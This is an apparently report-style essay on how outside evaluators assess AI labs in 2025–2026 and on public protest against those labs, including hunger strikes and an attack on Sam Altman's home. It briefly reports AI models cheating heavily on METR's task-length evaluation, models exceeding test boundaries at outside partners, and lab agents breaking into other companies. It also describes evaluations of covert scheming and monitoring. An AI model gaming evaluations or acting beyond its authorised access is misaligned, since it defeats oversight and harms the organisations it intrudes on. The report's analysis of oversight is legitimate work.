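For years, labs mostly gave evaluators early versions of a model shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The testers could not veto anything. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to an entry in its *Scheming research* dated 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the model.

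METR had a similar experience when it tried to measure how long a task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR said that none of its figures was a robust measurement. OpenAI disclosed the cheating in its system card and released the model. In July the model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

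Outside testing has its own dangers, because testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In September Amodei and then Altman promised embedded evaluators, with what Altman called "employee-like access". METR had already begun a separate investigation at Anthropic. Deeper access allowed it, over 11 weeks, to examine scores for unreleased models and interview researchers about how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

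METR's conclusions were awkward for Anthropic, which was two weeks from listing its shares. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She read the public report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a threshold it had told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the private version of the report.

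However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the removal made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but it would not justify keeping them from a government inspector if one existed.

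McCandlish also promised new safety measures in the coming weeks. The training delay and the 14-day rule on using new frontier models followed on 30 November. The rule addresses the danger METR had studied, so the assessment may have contributed, but Anthropic might already have planned both measures.

### The arrangement at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings.

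| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
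| Goodfire | models' inner workings during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the evaluators well chosen, but judged that the programme broke Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce will stay for six weeks. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. After the October firings, few employees are likely to volunteer bad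 news on those terms.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some restriction on access is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves between labs could carry secrets to a rival. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce itself acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

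### Pay, publication and the power to stop

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment. METR has said it accepts no funding from AI companies but uses free computing credits. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, resembles contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the lab for its next invitation and may soften criticism to get it.

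The rules on publication have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can say when redactions affect their conclusions, and Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but it should have a deadline, or a company could keep an embarrassing finding quiet until after a launch.

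The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. A lab may use its most capable systems privately for months, and the agents behind the summer's incidents included an unreleased one. Transluce could learn that such a model was deceptive and be unable to warn the public.

No published term lets any of the four evaluators stop a training run or a release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and can complain to the committee directly. The committee will therefore see evidence unedited by OpenAI's managers, at least about the tests Transluce is allowed to see. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December. OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and any refusals.

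## Public opposition to the labs and its effect on the field

Protesters, unlike employees and evaluators, can act without a lab's permission. Many people who worry about AI have still avoided protest because they feared that attacks would harden lab staff, executives or politicians against safety concerns. A leader like Amodei might stop listening to people who call him a villain. AI researchers might come to see safety as the cause of people who despise them, and if one political party took up the issue, the other might oppose it on principle.

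The opposite fear is that people who want good relations with the labs keep quiet about how dangerous they think the work is. Officials then hear mild concerns from the experts best placed to warn them, and reasonably conclude that the situation is under control.

### The reluctance to slow AI down

For years, people worried about extinction from AI mostly avoided publicly opposing the labs because they feared a backlash. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, observed that they had barely considered trying to slow the technology down, and collected their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would build the technology first. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers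 see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

Some people described campaigning against AI progress as "defecting" against friends in the labs. Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and many accept that the risk is serious, so asking for caution is cooperating with them. She added that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. If safety advocates expect the labs to punish them for speaking up, she wrote, they should say so rather than treat silence as a duty of friendship. Even if safety researchers had to stay on good terms with the labs, she argued, plenty of other people could campaign.

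She also thought restraint was more common than her colleagues assumed. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have all refrained from cloning people without an explicit agreement.

Grace is persuasive about what safety advocates owe the labs, but researchers could turn hostile even if they had no right to. When she and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, about 35% wanted AI to progress more slowly over the next five years, 38% wanted it to progress faster and 27% preferred the current speed. Many researchers might therefore support a campaign to slow AI down, but at least as many might oppose it.

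### Whether tactful silence is lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI company Conjecture, and a colleague who signed himself Gabe made the harsher accusation that many people in AI safety were lying about their views. They claimed that these people privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop and put the chance of everyone dying otherwise at more than 10%, but publicly promoted milder policies such as responsible scaling. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive, and that it makes anyone who does ask for a stop look like a crank. They complained that Amodei had used scaling policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme position, and said Paul Christiano's silence was the most conspicuous.

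*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* drew objections to its charge that people who stayed silent about a pause were being dishonest. One reader objected that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without lying. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, apparently by Christiano, the writer says that he had never hidden his views and had often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk. Another reader noted that many of the accused believed policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, so they may have been silent about a pause because they did not want one.

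The most informative reply came from someone who had interviewed people working on AI policy. He thought many of them worried most about an AI takeover but talked to officials about bioweapons, which were easier to take seriously. He did not consider this lying, because they believed in both dangers. But they also pressed newcomers to be discreet, for fear of "poisoning the well". For example, enthusiastic amateurs might propose a licensing scheme to congressional staff and show that they don't understand Congress. The staff might be polite, laugh about it later, and then dismiss the same idea when an established group brings it six months later.

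He believed this effect was real but suspected that the resulting caution stopped respectable opinion from ever shifting. Although "lying" is too strong a word for someone who would answer honestly if asked, Leahy and Gabe are right about the result. If 20 advisers each leave out their most alarming belief, an official hears 20 moderate opinions and cannot tell that anything was left out.

Another reader thought that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was dangerous, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher could state the danger of AI plainly without having to support a pause.

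### Whether blunt warnings work

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that plain speaking is also the better tactic. He describes a dinner where worried guests could only bring themselves to tell an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

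Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to name extinction explicitly and to ask for stronger rules. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance saw such regulation as an attempt to hold back an ordinary industry. He asked why legislators would request annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

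Nate Soares offered the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as better evidence. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave it qualified support. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. Praising a book is much less risky politically than voting for a law, so this is weak evidence that bluntness wins legislators' votes.

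Later events in California support the drafter. In 2025 the state passed a law that required less of the labs than SB 1047 would have. This doesn't settle the matter, because AI had advanced in the meantime and the governor had had a year to reconsider.

Readers of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* mostly argued about how to deliver the warning. Some warned against treating contested claims as obvious, since listeners feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid. Another warned that people dismiss appeals of the form "the chance is tiny but the stakes are enormous". Soares agreed, and said that people who believe the danger is large do a lot of damage by falling back on that argument. Soares also suspected that people sound hesitant because they are absorbed in disputes within the field, such as whether the risk is 25% or 90%. Buck Shlegeris thought a much bigger reason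 for muted warnings was that so many AI safety people work for AI companies.

### Asking lab staff to speak, and shaming those who stay

In 2025, some campaigners asked lab employees who would prefer an international ban to say so publicly, even while they kept their jobs. They asked senior staff to make sure that nobody suffered for speaking out. They urged everyone else to praise employees who did so and to be deeply suspicious of those who joined a lab and said nothing. They reasoned that governments won't negotiate a halt unless they know that the experts would welcome one, and that each silent expert makes this harder to know.

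Several lab researchers replied that they wanted a global halt or slowdown, including one who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. Others disagreed with a ban and resented the suggestion that staying silent was cowardly. One safety researcher argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside his lab, and that a well-argued internal memo would achieve more. He would have been surprised if even 50 lab employees had asked for every lab, including their own, to shut down.

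In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed the petition asking the government to pace AI development. Pacing is a milder request than a shutdown, so his guess about a shutdown may still be right. But he and others had expected the social risk of speaking out to keep numbers low, and that risk fell quickly once many people spoke together.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wanted to make working on advanced AI shameful. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* he proposed a non-violent movement that would use social, political and economic pressure. He later told other campaigners to call AI developers evil. He argued that people direct moral disapproval at other people more than at abstract risks, and that a parent who won't denounce someone endangering her children doesn't seem to believe in the danger.

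Some critics accepted stigmatizing the work but not the people doing it, because someone who is told he is evil has little reason to change his mind gradually. One doubted that stigma could work unless disapproval became almost universal, because researchers shunned by half of society can live happily in the other half. The discussion also caused a small backlash. A safety researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, said that commenters' comparisons to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann made him unwilling to deal with the people who made them. He remained open to talking with other critics.

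In September 2025 Miller told a conference of American nationalists that AI developers were traitors to the nation and apostates. A reader of *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* warned that if conservatives hear that AI is a liberal plot against them, liberals may decide that they ought to support it.

Concern about AI among the wider public was still bipartisan in 2025, when Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

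### From open letters to hunger strikes

In this report, "the radicalisation of the field" means the shift among people who work on AI safety from cooperating with the labs to opposing them. The term does not imply violence. Yudkowsky is the clearest individual case. Grace quotes him as having once worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs, but in March 2023 he called in *Time* for governments to shut down all large training runs.

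PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, began in the Netherlands that spring. Stop AI, a smaller American group that wants a permanent ban, followed in 2024 and blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In June 2025 PauseAI brought dozens of people to Google DeepMind's London office to complain about the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Two other men fasted outside Google DeepMind. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that he would stop developing frontier models if every other major lab did the same. Hassabis came close to saying so at Davos four months later, when an interviewer asked him a similar question. Nobody has shown that the hunger strike influenced his answer, but the demand was well chosen, because Hassabis could agree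 to it and give up almost nothing unless his rivals agreed too.

The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence followed in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on development until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The exact figures may be less reliable because a campaigning organisation wrote the questions, but the margin is very large.

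People dislike AI for many reasons besides the risk of extinction. The News International's *Man arrested for allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house* mentions an NBC News poll in which AI was less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. People may be worried about their jobs or their electricity bills. Campaigners can recruit people with these concerns as allies, but a politician could satisfy many of them without making a catastrophe any less likely.

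No known survey has followed the same safety researchers over these years, so it is hard to measure how far the field has moved. Three people went on hunger strike. Most of the petitioners presumably still work at the labs. Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe accused of silence, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and publishes his estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Many people seem to have become more outspoken while still cooperating with the labs.

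### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after police received a report that a man formerly involved with Stop AI had threatened to kill people there. Stop AI said it had expelled him for assaulting another member and renouncing nonviolence, and that it had warned the police.

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man soon afterwards outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* reports that investigators found a document with a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior people in AI. Police also detained two people over a separate shooting at Altman's home, and it was unclear whether the attacks were connected.

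Prosecutors charged the first suspect with attempted murder. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and new details about his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had written online about human extinction, which he blamed on "a few insecure men at the top", according to The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026).

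The attack brought PauseAI and Stop AI under scrutiny (Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026)). PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over roughly two years. None openly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)). In December the suspect wrote on the forum that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

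PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Stop AI said it did not "condone any violence whatsoever" and still hoped the industry would stop, as quoted in The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

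Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He linked the attack to a critical article about him, which he called incendiary, and to general anxiety about AI (NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Hints 'AI Anxiety' Behind Attack On His Home*). He also granted that some of the industry's critics were sincere.

Telling frightened people that a few named executives may kill everyone might make violence more likely. But the executives have issued the same warning themselves. An organised group can also give frightened people something lawful to do, and can notice when one of them becomes dangerous, as Stop AI apparently did in 2025.

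Attacks can also give a company a reason to watch peaceful critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to track activism against AI. A company whose industry has suffered a firebombing has good reason to look for threats, but if it also tracks lawful protest, it will give critics another reason to distrust the company.

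### What radical tactics do for moderate groups

Researchers have studied whether a movement's radical wing helps or hurts its moderates. It could help by making the moderates look reasonable, or hurt by making the whole movement look mad.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical faction affects support for a moderate one in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another faction that was either moderate or radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A faction with a radical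 agenda but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on several movements and found that people consistently supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics such as blocking highways. In five of the six experiments, people also became less supportive of the movement's cause.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new fossil fuel projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also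 tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The rise in support was small, and the study had no comparison group. A United Nations climate summit opened the same week, so the protest may not have caused all of the rise.

The results transfer poorly to AI in several respects:

- They concern what the public thinks of moderate campaigners. Much of the argument about AI concerns how executives and researchers will react, and nobody in these studies was the target of the protest.
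- The public already knew Friends of the Earth well. Few people could tell one AI safety group from another, so they may blame all of them for what one does, as some headlines did with PauseAI in April.
- Many moderates in AI safety work for the labs or depend on them for access, and a hostile lab could shut them out. Friends of the Earth does not need an oil company's permission to operate.
- Reading about an invented group's violence is a poor substitute for seeing a real attempt to kill someone. The results would not justify such an attempt even if it did help the moderates.

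The finding about agendas is some evidence against the hope, shared by Soares and by Leahy and Gabe, that stating extreme demands peacefully will make smaller ones respectable. In the experiments, tactics made the difference rather than the agenda. However, participants answered minutes after reading a short description, while campaigners expect opinion to shift over years.

### Pressure and concessions in 2026

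OpenAI and Anthropic, which attracted much of the protest, moved towards their critics in 2026. This is evidence against the strongest fears of a backlash, in which the most heavily criticised labs would become more hostile to safety. By the end of November, both were asking for binding limits that resembled a milder version of PauseAI's demands. Amodei had complained in January about the least sensible voices in the debate, but by September he was calling for a slower pace of AI development.

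A lab can evidently make concessions in public while taking a harder line against its critics elsewhere. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, though it denies that their concerns were the reason. In 2025 it had subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticised its restructuring, saying that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Greg Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws.

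Trump and his advisers stayed hostile, while California sued OpenAI and voters elected more Democrats, who were more likely to pass safety laws. The hostility in Washington is poor evidence that protest backfires, because much of it was directed at the labs. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, even though the company was lobbying politely for modest rules. Cruz and Vance had objected to mild regulation in similar terms.

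It is much harder to show that protest caused the concessions. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, and did not mention campaigners. By the time the labs made their November proposals, Coxon had resigned, Democrats had won the midterms and Anthropic had listed its shares. An executive responding to any of these events, rather than to protest, would have acted in much the same way.

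Accidents seem to predict what the labs did better than protests do, though with so few companies the evidence is only suggestive. Hunger strikes, the statement on superintelligence and months of protest came before the summer's accidents, and in that period Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The firebombing in April also led to no known change in safety policy. The labs acted after their own agents had broken into other companies. Meta delayed a model after such an accident, although campaigners against extinction had paid it less attention than its rivals. Google, which they had picketed, is not known to have paused anything after its break-ins.

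Protest may still have helped by changing how the labs interpreted the accidents, though this effect would be almost impossible to measure. Without years of public warnings, executives, journalists and legislators might have treated a swarm of runaway agents as an ordinary security failure.

The best example of public pressure working without an accident is a small one from May 2024. OpenAI withdrew its threat to take shares from former employees who criticised it, days after Vox exposed the threat. The complaint was specific, journalists had the documents, and OpenAI could fix the problem without falling behind its competitors.
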